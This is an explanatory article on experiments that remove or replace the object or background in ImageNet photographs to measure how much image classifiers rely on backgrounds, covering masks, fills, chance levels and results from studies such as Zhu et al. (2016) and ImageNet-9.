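# Background-only and foreground-removed image classification experiments

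## What is removed, what replaces it, and what the accuracy means

Background-only and foreground-removed experiments measure which parts of a picture an image classifier uses. The experimenter deletes the labelled object from a photograph, deletes everything except the object, or pastes the object onto a different photograph, then counts how often the classifier still gives the correct name. Researchers run these tests because objects tend to appear in the same surroundings, and a classifier may learn the surroundings too. Most photographs of boats contain water, for example, so a program that learns "boat" from photographs may also learn something about water. Researchers have run such tests on everyday photographs, radar images, crops and medical scans. The resulting percentages mean little unless the reader knows how the object was removed, what replaced it, and how the classifier was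 trained.

### Classifiers and ImageNet

An image classifier computes a score for every label on a fixed list and returns the label with the highest score for a given picture. Its developers train it by running a large collection of labelled pictures (the training set) through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing the numbers so that the correct label scores higher. They then run the classifier on a test set of pictures not used in training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the correct label has the highest score. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five highest. Guessing at random among K labels gives a top-1 accuracy of 1/K, called the chance level, which is 50% with two labels, 11.1% with nine and 0.1% with a thousand.

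These experiments usually take their pictures from ImageNet, in particular the version made for a yearly competition that began in 2010. It has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training pictures and 50,000 more that researchers commonly use for testing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and gave each one a single label. Because of this, if a photograph of a dog on a sofa is labelled as a dog, the sofa counts as background even though it is also an object.

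Nearly all the classifiers in these experiments are one of two kinds of neural network. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture to detect local patterns such as edges, and stacks many layers of filters so that later ones respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and passes information between them over many layers. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) examines the internal workings of a common type of vision transformer, in which an extra element called the CLS token collects information from all the patches and is used to produce the final answer. Neither kind of network has a built-in division between object and surroundings, so grass pixels go through the same computation as cow pixels.

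Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures has risen a good deal over the period these experiments cover. *MAPS* (2026) lists a top-1 accuracy of 56.5% for AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base, a much later convolutional network. A vision transformer in *ViT-5* (2026) reached 86.0% after training on ImageNet alone.

### Masks and fills

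The foreground of a picture is the set of pixels that belong to the labelled object, and the background is all the other pixels. To separate them, an experimenter needs a mask, which marks the pixels to remove. The mask that takes the least work to make is a bounding box, the upright rectangle that fits tightly around the object. A segmentation mask follows the object's outline and is drawn by a person or a program. ImageNet has bounding boxes for more than a million of its pictures. In 2011, the ImageNet competition's second year, its organisers added a localisation task, in which an algorithm must also draw a box around the object. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the task was meant to test whether algorithms learn the appearance of the object itself rather than its context.

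A bounding box around a cow also contains the grass between its legs, so deleting the box removes some background and cropping to it keeps some. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) acknowledge this about their own foreground pictures in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*. Using the object's outline instead avoids this problem, but when the object is deleted, the shape of the hole can reveal what it was.

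A network takes a number for every pixel as input, so the experimenter has to put something in the deleted area, called the fill. The fill may be plain black or grey, a blurred version of the original, random noise, a repeated strip of the surrounding background, or inpainting, in which a generative model invents plausible content for the gap. A background-only image has the object removed and the gap filled. An object-only image keeps the object and puts a neutral fill everywhere else, and a composite image shows an object from one picture on the background of another. Bersch and colleagues made all three types from ImageNet pictures, with inpainted backgrounds and with cut-out objects on black, white and noise.

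Any fill can bias the results. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), a study of telling individual jaguars apart, turned to inpainting because blacking out the animal leaves a jaguar-shaped hole. This is a case of mask leakage, where the shape, size or position of the removed area carries information about the label. But inpainting can put back what the mask removed. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), the study behind the nine-class dataset ImageNet-9, used tiled background instead, because a learned inpainting model might fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. Large black patches also look like nothing in the training set, so some errors may come from the odd look of the fill rather than from the missing object. This is called missingness bias.

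### Background signal and background reliance

An experimenter can use background-only images in two ways. The first is to train a new network on them and test it on other background-only images. These images don't contain the object, so any accuracy above chance must come from the background or from leaks in the mask. The score measures background signal, the information about the label that the background holds. The second is to take a classifier trained on ordinary photographs and test it on the background-only images without further training. This measures the classifier's background reliance, the degree to which its answers depend on the background.

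A network trained on backgrounds can score much higher on background-only images than one trained on ordinary photographs. Zhu and colleagues blacked out the object boxes in ImageNet pictures and tested two copies of AlexNet on the same 50,000 background images. The copy trained on background images correctly named the missing object in 14.41% of cases, and the copy trained on ordinary photographs did so in 3.83%, against a chance level of 0.1%. The ordinary network either did not learn much of the information in the backgrounds or could not use it once a black rectangle covered the middle of the picture.

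The higher figure is not evidence about ordinary classifiers, though similar results have been misread that way in research on language. Some language tasks give a model two sentences and ask whether the second follows from the first, and models trained on the second sentence alone do much better than chance. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that this establishes only that the second sentence contains information about the label. A model with access to both sentences may not rely on that information. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), researchers took items that a model had got right from the second sentence alone and edited the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. They found that models trained on both sentences could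 still adjust their answers to the edit. Elazar and colleagues later tested more tasks and found that reliance on half the input varied with the dataset.

How much a network relies on a feature also depends on how easy the feature is to learn. In the experiments of *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks preferred an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 to a difficult one with a predictivity of 0.9. So the strength of the background signal does not determine how much a classifier will use it, and a classifier can rely on a weak signal that is easy to learn. A low score from background-only training also does not prove that the background is harmless, because some patterns appear only in the whole input, as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates for pairs of sentences. For example, a background that does not predict the class by itself might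 still affect which of two similarly shaped animals a classifier chooses.

If an ordinary classifier is less accurate on pictures with a hole in them, the cause may be the missing content or the unfamiliar look of the input. Elazar and colleagues reject the simple version of the test for this reason. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a statistical measure, model reliance, that avoids this problem by replacing a variable instead of removing it. The measure is a fixed model's error when one variable takes its value from another, independently drawn case, divided by the model's original error. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. The replacement value is wrong for that case, but it is still a real value of the variable. The equivalent for pictures is to swap the background.

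Swapping the background also shows what the classifier does when object and background disagree, which removing it cannot. If the grass is removed from a picture of a cow, nothing competes with the cow, but if the grass is replaced with a beach, the beach does. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, explain why removal and conflict tests can give different results. Earlier researchers had combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, found that convolutional networks mostly went with the texture, and concluded that the networks depend on texture. Burgert and colleagues instead smoothed the texture away. A standard network, ResNet-50, kept 80% of its normal accuracy, whereas scrambling small-scale shape left it with 28%. A network can therefore follow one cue in a conflict because it is conspicuous, even though losing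 another cue would reduce its accuracy more. Their evidence concerns shape and texture, but there seems to be no reason why this would not also apply to objects and backgrounds.

### Cows and camels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most pictures of cows are taken in green pastures and most pictures of camels in deserts. Such a dataset might have 100 pictures of cows, 90 on grass and 10 on sand, and 100 pictures of camels, 90 on sand and 10 on grass.

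One classifier uses only the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" and is right on 90% of the original pictures. Pasting every animal onto a background drawn at random from all 200 pictures lowers its accuracy to 50%, because half of those backgrounds are grass, whatever the animal. Swapping the backgrounds of the two classes puts 90 of the cows on sand and 90 of the camels on grass, so the rule is right only for the other 20 animals, which is 10%.

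A second classifier relies only on the animal and identifies it correctly 85% of the time in all three conditions. On background-only images, it has no animal to use and scores 50%.

A third classifier is closer to what one would expect of a real network. Suppose the animal is unmistakable in 70% of the pictures and unrecognisable in the rest. This classifier uses the animal when it can and the grass or sand when it cannot.

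| Classifier | Original | Random backgrounds | Exchanged backgrounds | Background-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 90% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Object reader | 85% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Object first, then background | 97% | 85% | 73% | 90% |

A network trained on background-only images from this collection would learn the grass rule and score 90%. That score describes the collection, so it would be the same even if the classifier under study were the object reader, which doesn't use the background at all. Accuracy on the ordinary test set doesn't show whether a classifier relies on the background either. If anything, it is misleading, since the background rule scores five points higher than the object reader there.

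The bottom row shows why background-only accuracy cannot replace a background-swap test. The mixed classifier and the pure background rule both score 90% with the animal removed, but with exchanged backgrounds the mixed classifier scores 73% and the background rule 10%. The BG-gap is the drop in accuracy from backgrounds of the object's own class to random ones. In this example it is 40 points for the background rule, 12 for the mixed classifier and zero for the object reader. Errors, however, increase fivefold in both cases where accuracy drops, from 10% to 50% for the background rule and from 3% to 15% for the mixed classifier. Accurate classifiers start with few errors, so a modest loss in points can multiply their error rate several times.

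### Scores from tasks with different numbers of classes

Chance accuracy depends on the number of classes, and experiments on ImageNet pictures have used 9, 127 and 1,000. This makes their results hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues ran their background experiment twice on the same pictures, once with the original 1,000 classes and once with these merged into 127 broader ones. The network trained on backgrounds scored 14.41% with 1,000 classes and 41.65% with 127. The background signal looks nearly three times as strong with 127 classes when measured in points above chance (40.9 against 14.3), but nearly three times as strong with 1,000 when measured in multiples of chance (144 against 53).

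*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) derives how accuracy changes with the number of classes, assuming that the classes are drawn at random from a large pool and that the classifier scores each label separately. For any picture, let U be the probability that the correct label outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. With k classes, the correct label must outscore k − 1 others, so the expected accuracy is the average of U^(k−1) over all pictures. Accuracy therefore depends strongly on k, even though the distribution of U does not change with k.

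Points above chance and multiples of chance both change with the number of classes, even when the evidence in the background stays the same. Suppose a lottery picks the predicted label, and the background gives the correct label nine tickets while each wrong label holds one. With k classes, the correct label wins with probability 9/(k + 8), which is a special case of the formula. Accuracy is then 52.9% with 9 classes, 6.7% with 127, and 0.9% with 1,000. These accuracies are 41.8, 5.9 and 0.8 points above chance, or 4.8, 8.5 and 8.9 times chance.

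Merging classes also removes some mistakes, since a terrier that the network takes for a spaniel counts as correct once both are "dog". *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) adds that accuracy usually falls as the number of classes grows, but by an amount that varies with the classifier and dataset, so no fixed formula converts accuracy on one list of classes to accuracy on another. Comparisons are safe only within one task, either between two models on the same pictures and the same list, or between one model's scores on original and altered pictures.

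*Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues, 2026) does not follow this restriction. It compares eight sets of plant photographs by points above chance. It rejects multiples of chance because an accuracy of 2% where chance is 1% is double chance but only one point above it. That objection is fair, but points are biased too. The four datasets rated high in contextual bias have two, nine, two and five classes, while the two rated low have 102 and 27. The number of classes probably explains some of that ordering.

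The 1/K formula is a sensible baseline only if the classes are about equally frequent. On DeepWeeds, a set of weed photographs with nine classes, Dalal and colleagues found that networks trained on whole pictures averaged 51.7% accuracy on small patches cut mostly from the corners, far above the 11.1% expected from random guessing. But the average accuracy per class was close to 11%, which is what a classifier gets by giving the same answer every time. When they reduced every class in the test set to the same size, overall accuracy fell to about chance.

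## ImageNet with the objects blanked out

Researchers were measuring the effect of backgrounds before neural networks came to dominate image recognition. In *Local Features and Kernels for Classification of Texture and Object Categories*, Zhang, Marszałek and colleagues (2007) studied a method that treats a picture as an unordered collection of small patches. A detector picks out corners and blobs, a formula turns each patch into 128 numbers describing the directions of its edges, and a clustering step condenses the patches into 40 groups. A support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period, then uses those groups to decide whether the picture contains an object such as a bicycle. The method doesn't try to locate the object, so it treats patches of road the same way as patches of car.

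The pictures came from the 2005 PASCAL competition, which had four categories (bicycles, cars, motorbikes and people), 684 training pictures and two test sets. The first test set had 689 pictures from the same sources as the training pictures, and the second had 956 from Google searches. Annotators had drawn a rectangle around each object, so the researchers could separate the patches inside the rectangles from those outside. The experiment treated each picture as an unordered collection of patches, so deleting some left no hole to fill.

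When trained and tested only on patches outside the object, the classifier could often tell the category in the first test set. It did much worse on the second, where its performance on bicycles was close to chance. Zhang and colleagues published these results as curves of correct detections against false alarms, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracy percentages in later work. Their 2005 technical report adds that 172 of the 216 motorbike pictures in the first test set came from an older collection, CalTech6, and that most of the motorbike pictures have very little clutter. An almost empty background was therefore probably a good sign of a motorbike in that test set.

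The background did not improve recognition when the object was visible. Classifiers that used only the patches inside the rectangle did best, adding the original background made them worse, and adding backgrounds shuffled between pictures made them worse still. Part of the advantage of the inside patches must come from the rectangle, since a person had already marked where the object was. Backgrounds did help in training. On ordinary test pictures, classifiers trained with original or shuffled backgrounds beat those trained on objects alone, which had been trained without clutter.

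### Cutting ImageNet into objects and backgrounds

Zhu and colleagues studied the question using neural networks and ImageNet. They had bounding boxes for 544,539 of the 1,281,167 training pictures and for all 50,000 test pictures, and they made three new training sets.

The foreground set has each picture with bounding boxes cropped to the smallest rectangle that contains all its boxes, and any gaps between the boxes are blacked out. The background set keeps the whole frame of these pictures and blacks out every box. The hybrid set has all 1,281,167 pictures, and only those with boxes are cropped.

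Blacking out a large object can leave almost nothing to learn from, so they dropped training pictures with less than half of their background left. That reduced the background set to 289,031 pictures, under a quarter of the original number. They did not apply the rule to the test pictures, so some of those must be almost entirely black, which probably lowers the background score somewhat.

They then trained a separate AlexNet on each set for the same 450,000 steps. That is about 90 passes through the original pictures but about 400 through the background set, which raises the risk that the network memorises its training pictures. To counter this, they increased dropout, the share of units that training switches off at random, to 0.7 for the two smaller sets. On blanked test pictures, the background network scored 14.41% top-1 and 29.62% top-5, compared with 0.5% top-5 by chance.

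Zhu and colleagues also looked at which image patches most strongly activated the units in each network's last convolutional layer. In the foreground network, these patches often showed one kind of object, such as a dog's face or a shop front. In the background network, they tended to recur across classes, and one unit responded to a type of outdoor scene found around jetties, viaducts and space shuttles. Such a scene narrows the possible classes but doesn't identify a single one, which is consistent with the background network's top-5 score being twice its top-1 score.

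### Testing each network on the other pictures

The most useful part of the study is a cross-evaluation of every network on every kind of test picture. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

| Network trained on | Full pictures | Cropped objects | Blanked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Cropped objects | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Blanked pictures | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |
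| Hybrid set | 52.89% | 61.29% | 3.48% |

The ordinary network's accuracy of 3.83% on blanked pictures is 38 times chance, so it learned something from backgrounds or from traces of the object that the boxes didn't cover.

The background network's 4.26% in the first column helps to explain why it does so much better than the ordinary network on blanked pictures. It loses 70% of its accuracy when it moves from blanked pictures to full ones, even though the full ones contain the same background plus the object. Either the object's pixels, which were absent from its training pictures, interfere with its predictions, or the network had been relying partly on the black rectangle. The ordinary network was trained on pictures without rectangles and tested here on pictures with them, so its accuracy may suffer for a similar reason. Its 3.83% could therefore understate how much it uses the background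 of a normal photograph.

The ordinary network's accuracy falls by 7.46 points when the pictures are cropped to the object. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network cannot use its ability to recognise contexts on these pictures. Cropping also enlarges the object, so the drop does not measure reliance on the background alone. The foreground network's accuracy falls further, by 27.40 points, when the surroundings are restored. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that it has learned very little about contexts and that the surroundings confuse it. The smaller size of the object in a full picture probably also contributes. This matches the older result on PASCAL, where classifiers trained on objects alone did worse on cluttered pictures.

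The foreground network was more accurate on cropped objects (60.82%) than the ordinary network was on full pictures (58.19%), even though it trained on fewer than half as many images. This doesn't show that backgrounds are harmful, because cropping again reveals the object's location.

The two lowest scores in the table, 1.44% and 1.69%, are still more than ten times chance. A network trained on only objects or only backgrounds would probably do little better than chance on the other if the boxes separated the two perfectly and their shapes gave no clue to the class. But cropped objects keep some background in their corners, and blanked pictures can keep parts of an object. The hybrid network's 3.48% on blanked pictures is close to the ordinary network's score, which makes sense because 57% of the hybrid's training pictures were whole.

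### Accuracy and object size

Zhu and colleagues grouped the test pictures into ten subsets by how much of the frame the object fills. Each subset contains all pictures up to some limit, such as 30%, and the last one is the complete test set. The background network was more accurate on pictures with smaller objects, and the other three networks were more accurate on pictures with larger ones. The differences among those three networks shrank when the subsets included objects filling more than 80% of the frame.

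The obvious explanation for the background network's curve is that a small object leaves more background to learn from. Another is that the network never trained on a picture with more than half its area blacked out, so large black rectangles were unfamiliar. Objects that look small in a picture may also be the ones that photographers show in a typical setting. The curves do not distinguish between these explanations.

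### People against the network

To test whether people could also guess the missing object, Zhu and colleagues recruited volunteers who knew the 127 merged classes. The volunteers made five guesses for each of 256 pictures, taking around two minutes per picture. On cropped objects, their first guess was right 81.25% of the time, against 75.32% for AlexNet. On blanked pictures, it was right 18.36% of the time, against 41.65% for AlexNet, and their top-5 accuracy was 39.84%, against 73.79%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that networks use backgrounds much better than people, who classify mainly by the object.

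The small sample doesn't explain the gap. A score of 18.36% is 47 pictures out of 256, which has a margin of error of roughly five points either way, and the network was ahead by 23 points. The unequal preparation is a bigger weakness. The network had trained on 289,031 labelled blanked pictures, while Zhu and colleagues mention no such practice for the volunteers, who also had to keep 127 classes in mind. Zhu and colleagues also don't give the number of volunteers, so readers can't tell how much individuals differed. A network can also learn patterns in the dataset that no person would know, including the typical size of the black rectangle for each class.

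People have done much better in a different version of the task. In *Lift-the-flap*, Zhang, Tseng and colleagues (2019) hid one object behind a black box in each of 573 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 categories of object. They blurred everything else, and participants could click on spots to sharpen them before typing any noun. An answer was correct if it matched a word that other people had used for the visible object. Online participants scored 36.7% after one click and 48.4% after eight, and four people tested in the laboratory reached 56.3% when the picture stayed up for 1.6 seconds. A network built for the task scored slightly lower than the online participants, with 33.3% after one click and 45.0% after eight. These results show that 18.36% is not a general limit on what people can infer from a background, but they don't contradict that score, because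 MSCOCO scenes usually hold several objects and so give more clues than many ImageNet photographs.

In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022) addressed the problem of unequal preparation by using objects that were new to everyone. They replaced household objects in simulated rooms with invented shapes, showed people 40 short clips of the shapes in place, and then hid each shape behind a black box. Their best model, which had learned about contexts from photographs of familiar objects, named the hidden shape correctly more often than people did, including people who had learned the shapes' names during training, though both were far from perfect. People who trained for longer in the laboratory scored 9.7 points higher than those tested online. Models thus seem to have some advantage at guessing hidden objects, but its size depends heavily on how much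 practice people get and on the kind of scene around the box. The 23-point gap in the ImageNet test is probably larger than the models' real advantage.

### Adding the background network to the others

Combining a background network with an object network should help if backgrounds hold information that the object network lacks. Zhu and colleagues combined them by taking a weighted sum of the two networks' final class scores. With the true box supplied at test time, adding the background network raised the foreground network's accuracy from 60.82% to 61.75% and the hybrid network's from 61.29% to 62.52%. The background network is right 14.41% of the time by itself, but adds about one point when the object is available. Presumably the two networks succeed on many of the same pictures, or the background's evidence is too weak to change the answer. A weighted sum may also miss gains that joint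 training would produce.

Combining the hybrid and ordinary networks gave the largest gain, reaching 65.63% accuracy, 7.44 points above the ordinary network alone. This gain has little to do with backgrounds, because the hybrid network had the benefit of a crop that a person had drawn.

In practice, the object's location isn't given, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the test using likely locations proposed by a program called EdgeBox. They took its top 100 proposals for each picture, treated each in turn as the object and the rest of the picture as background, and averaged the scores. In about 81% of pictures, at least one proposal closely matched the object's true box. Adding the background network raised the hybrid network's accuracy from 45.58% to 48.08%, still well below the ordinary network's 58.19% on the full picture. Only the combination of the hybrid and ordinary networks exceeded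 the ordinary network alone, at 60.36%.

This last gain did not come from using more crops of each picture, because Zhu and colleagues found that averaging the ordinary network's predictions over 100 crops left its accuracy at 58.08%. But averaging two separately trained networks often improves accuracy whatever they were trained on, so a pair of ordinary AlexNets would have been the better comparison.

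### White patches and 32 trained networks

AlexNet was already an old design in 2016. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 pretrained networks, some of them trained on about a billion images. They did not train any networks on blanked images, so their experiment measures background reliance and corresponds to the 3.83% in the table above. They covered the boxed objects with white, which they expected to affect the output less than random noise would.

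| Network | Unmodified pictures | Object covered in white |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 0.89% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 76.5% | 0.93% |
| ResNet101 | 80.7% | 1.55% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 81.7% | 2.28% |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 83.6% | 3.78% |
| Swsl-ResNext50 | 84.6% | 3.75% |
| ResNext101-32x48d | 87.4% | 5.88% |

More accurate networks also named the missing object more often. Sehwag and colleagues attribute this to expressive power, meaning a network's capacity to learn complicated patterns. But the two most accurate networks in the table were also trained on far more pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate capacity. The more accurate networks also did better when the researchers kept the object and replaced its background with white or a texture. A better network seems to use whichever part of the picture remains more effectively, so a higher score with the object covered doesn't mean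 that it depends more on the background.

ResNet-18 is a stronger network than AlexNet but scores 0.89% where AlexNet scored 3.83%. The choice of test pictures probably accounts for much of the difference. Sehwag and colleagues used 31,801 of the 50,000 pictures, leaving out those where the object covered less than 5% or more than 70% of the frame. They report that most networks still gave the right answer for very small objects after masking, so the filter removed the pictures that were easiest to classify from the background (or leftover traces). Zhu and colleagues kept all 50,000. The studies also used different fill colours, and neither varied the fill and the selection of pictures separately.

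Sehwag and colleagues also warn that ImageNet's boxes can miss objects. In a picture of several ants, a box may cover only some of them, so a network can answer "ant" by recognising one that is still visible. They therefore compare each network with ResNet-18, assuming that faulty boxes affect all networks alike. That assumption is doubtful, because a stronger network should also be better at recognising the uncovered ants.

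The boxes seem mostly accurate. *Corner Cases* (2025) later compared them with boxes from Grounding DINO, a general object-finding model, and found an average overlap of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was below 0.8 in 139 of the 1,000 classes. The paper concludes that the amount of leftover object is negligible, but when scores are between 1% and 6%, leftovers in even one picture in a hundred could make a visible difference.

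Top-1 accuracy may also miss evidence that the network has found. Many modern classifiers divide the picture into a grid, compute features for each cell, and average the cells before choosing a label. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, skipped the averaging and read off a label for each cell. With the boxed objects covered, at least one background cell gave the correct class in 24.6% of pictures for EfficientNet, the lowest of five classifiers, and in 37.9% for MaxViT, the highest. This test is much looser than top-1 accuracy, since only one of a picture's many cells has to be right, but the results indicate that the surroundings of the object often contain some local evidence for the label, which averaging can hide.

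### The rectangle as a clue

Xiao and colleagues accept that the AlexNet experiment shows a network can classify from backgrounds, but they object that the large black rectangle in every picture introduces its own biases. A network trained on such pictures can learn, for instance, that a tall narrow hole is more likely to have held a bottle than a car. Some of the 14.41% may come from this mask leakage, and Xiao and colleagues later measured a small leak of this kind on their own nine-class pictures. The rectangle is unlikely to explain everything, since Bersch and colleagues found that 35 classifiers all scored above chance on backgrounds where inpainting had replaced the object.

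For the ordinary network, missingness bias probably has the opposite effect and lowers the score, so the gap between 14.41% and 3.83% does not come only from what the two networks learned about backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues could have measured directly how much the black rectangles reveal about the class by training another AlexNet on the rectangles alone, with uniform grey in place of the background, but they did not run that control.

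## ImageNet-9: what can be classified from the background alone

Xiao and colleagues at MIT designed ImageNet-9 partly to avoid the black rectangles of the AlexNet experiment. It consists of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, together with seven altered versions of the set. Three versions lack the object, and the other four keep it but change its surroundings. Some of those four are the composites used to calculate the BG-gap.

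### Nine groups of classes

Too few ImageNet pictures have bounding boxes to support a task with all 1,000 labels, so Xiao and colleagues merged classes using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree. Every ImageNet class is an entry in that tree, so choosing a higher entry, such as "bird", collects all the classes below it. The groups are dog (116 classes), bird (52), vehicle (42), reptile (36), carnivore (35), insect (27), musical instrument (26), primate (20) and fish (16). The carnivore group must leave out dogs, since it has fewer classes than the dog group. The nine groups cover 370 of the 1,000 classes. Seven are animals, so the results may not carry over to household objects or food.

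ImageNet-9 includes only pictures with exactly one bounding box, as most pictures with bounding boxes have. Pictures were then discarded at random from the larger groups until each group had 5,045 for training and 450 for testing, or 45,405 and 4,050 in all. With nine groups of equal size, chance accuracy is 11.1%.

Five of the altered versions need the object's outline, not just its box. ImageNet has no outlines for these pictures, so Xiao and colleagues traced them with GrabCut, an older algorithm that doesn't use neural networks. GrabCut starts from a rough division of the picture into object and surroundings, usually a rectangle. It estimates which colours are typical of each side and reassigns every pixel to the side it fits better, favouring borders along sharp changes of colour. It repeats these steps until the border stops changing. It should separate a red bird from a blue sky more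 easily than a brown lizard from a brown rock.

To limit the damage from bad outlines and boxes, the researchers checked the test set by hand and removed pictures where GrabCut had kept a lot of background or missed the object. They also removed background-only pictures that still showed a member of the class, which happens when ImageNet's annotators boxed only one of two dogs. This addresses Sehwag and colleagues' concern about leftover ants. The researchers did not clean the training pictures this way, so a network could still learn to spot leftover dogs, but that would help it little on the cleaned test pictures.

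### Black box, tiled box and silhouette

The simplest of the three background-only versions paints the bounding box black, as Zhu and colleagues had done. Xiao and colleagues left out pictures in which the box covers more than 90% of the frame, since these would be almost entirely black.

The tiled version hides the box better. A program finds the largest horizontal or vertical strip that lies entirely outside the box, repeats it to cover a whole frame, and copies the matching part of that frame into the box. If a bird sits near the bottom of a photograph, the strip may be the sky above it, and copies of that sky fill the box. The fill has roughly the right colours, but the repeats and the edges of the box often remain visible.

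The silhouette version uses the GrabCut outline instead of the box and paints only the object black. It preserves more of the real background than the other two versions, but the black region has the shape of the object.

Xiao and colleagues rejected inpainting because it might, for example, add an insect to a flower, a particular problem here because "insect" is one of the nine classes. They also considered the better inpainting methods of the time slow and inaccurate on large holes, which many ImageNet objects leave when removed.

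### What networks learn from the backgrounds

They trained copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on each version and tested every copy on every version. The table shows top-1 accuracy for some of these combinations. The enlarged set, IN-9L, adds pictures without bounding boxes and is about four times as big as ImageNet-9.

| Network trained on | Black box | Tiled box | Silhouette | Unaltered pictures |
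|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 54.30% | 42.54% | 37.85% | 42.10% |
| Tiled box | 38.49% | 50.25% | 40.84% | 49.06% |
| Silhouette | 36.79% | 42.52% | 70.91% | 48.94% |
| Unaltered pictures | 32.94% | 40.54% | 42.22% | 85.95% |
| Enlarged unaltered set | 34.02% | 43.60% | 55.78% | 96.32% |
| Objects on black | 23.58% | 22.59% | 27.90% | 54.62% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 15.33% | 14.62% | 26.72% | 73.23% |

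All three background networks score far above chance (11.1%) on the kind of picture they were trained on, and they still classify between 42% and 49% of unaltered pictures correctly. With 4,050 test pictures, the sampling error is about 1.5 points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap from chance.

The tiled network's accuracy barely changes when the object is put back, going from 50.25% to 49.06%. It has apparently learned to classify the background and mostly ignores the object, although gains on some pictures could also be cancelling losses on others. In the earlier study, AlexNet trained on backgrounds lost 70% of its accuracy on full pictures, while the black-box network here loses 22%. Part of the difference is probably that nine broad groups are easier to tell apart than 1,000 narrow classes.

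The black-box network loses 11.8 points of accuracy when tested on tiled pictures, and the tiled network loses the same amount when tested on black-box pictures, even though the backgrounds are the same. Each network must therefore have learned something about its own fill as well as about the background.

Which fill gives higher accuracy also depends on the training. Networks trained on unaltered pictures score higher with tiles than with black boxes, by 7.6 points for the standard set and 9.6 for the enlarged one. When networks are trained on the same fill they are tested with, black boxes score 4 points higher than tiles. Missingness bias probably lowers the black-box scores of networks that never saw black boxes in training, and mask leakage probably raises the scores of networks trained on them. Tiling weakens both effects, so its scores are a better estimate of how much the backgrounds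 reveal about the class.

A network trained on unaltered pictures also learns most of that information. It scores 40.54% on tiled pictures, against 50.25% for a network trained on them, so its margin over chance is three quarters as large. For AlexNet on 1,000 classes, the corresponding fraction was about a quarter. A network trained to separate fish from primates evidently learns to use the surroundings, though this doesn't establish that it needs them when the fish is visible.

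The nine-group scores are lower than one might expect from the earlier work. Zhu and colleagues' background network, an AlexNet, reached 41.65% with 127 classes, while ResNet-50 reached 54.30% with only nine groups, less than 13 points higher. But AlexNet was trained on more than six times as many blanked pictures, so more training data might raise ResNet-50's score.

### Why the silhouettes score so high

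The silhouette network's 70.91% is the highest background-only figure in the study, and much of it comes from the object's outline, which can show, for example, the wings and tail of a bird. When the same network gets rectangular boxes, its accuracy drops to 36.79% with black boxes and 42.52% with tiled ones, so roughly 28 to 34 points depend on the silhouette. On unaltered pictures, it does no better than the tiled network. Silhouettes also preserve more of the background close to the object, which may contribute a little, but the networks trained on boxes cannot use it and score only 38% to 41% on silhouettes.

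Networks that had little chance to learn about backgrounds can also use the outlines to classify images. The network trained on objects with random backgrounds scores 26.72% on silhouettes and 15.33% on black boxes, a difference of more than 11 points that the backgrounds can hardly explain.

Xiao and colleagues used the same comparison to ask whether more training data helps a network to use shape. Training on the enlarged set of unaltered pictures instead of the standard one raised accuracy by about 1 point on black boxes and by 13.6 points on silhouettes, from 42.22% to 55.78%. The table supports their conclusion that extra data may teach networks to use shape more effectively, but their text is less reliable. They write that the network trained on the standard set performs similarly on silhouettes and black boxes, but in the table it scores 9.3 points higher on silhouettes. They put the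 same gap at about 13 points for the network trained on the enlarged set, but in the table it is 21.8.

The effect is larger still for networks trained on all of ImageNet. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) found that such a ResNet-50 scored 11.4% on black boxes, 16.3% on tiles and 45.9% on silhouettes. They point out that a perfectly shaped cutout still provides substantial information about the object, so they decline to predict whether a model that attends to objects should do better or worse on it. A high silhouette score is thus weak evidence of background reliance, and quoting only the 45.9% or only the 11.4% would give opposite impressions of this network.

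### How much the box gives away

Removing a rectangle around an object reveals less about the object than removing its exact outline. To measure how much the rectangle still reveals, Xiao and colleagues tested networks that could not have learned which backgrounds go with which group. A network trained on objects cut out and placed on black scored about 23% on the two boxed versions, roughly 12 points above chance. Another, trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, which carry no information about the label, scored about 15%. The researchers attribute both results to the size of the box and suggest that size is harder for a network to judge against a busy background than against black.

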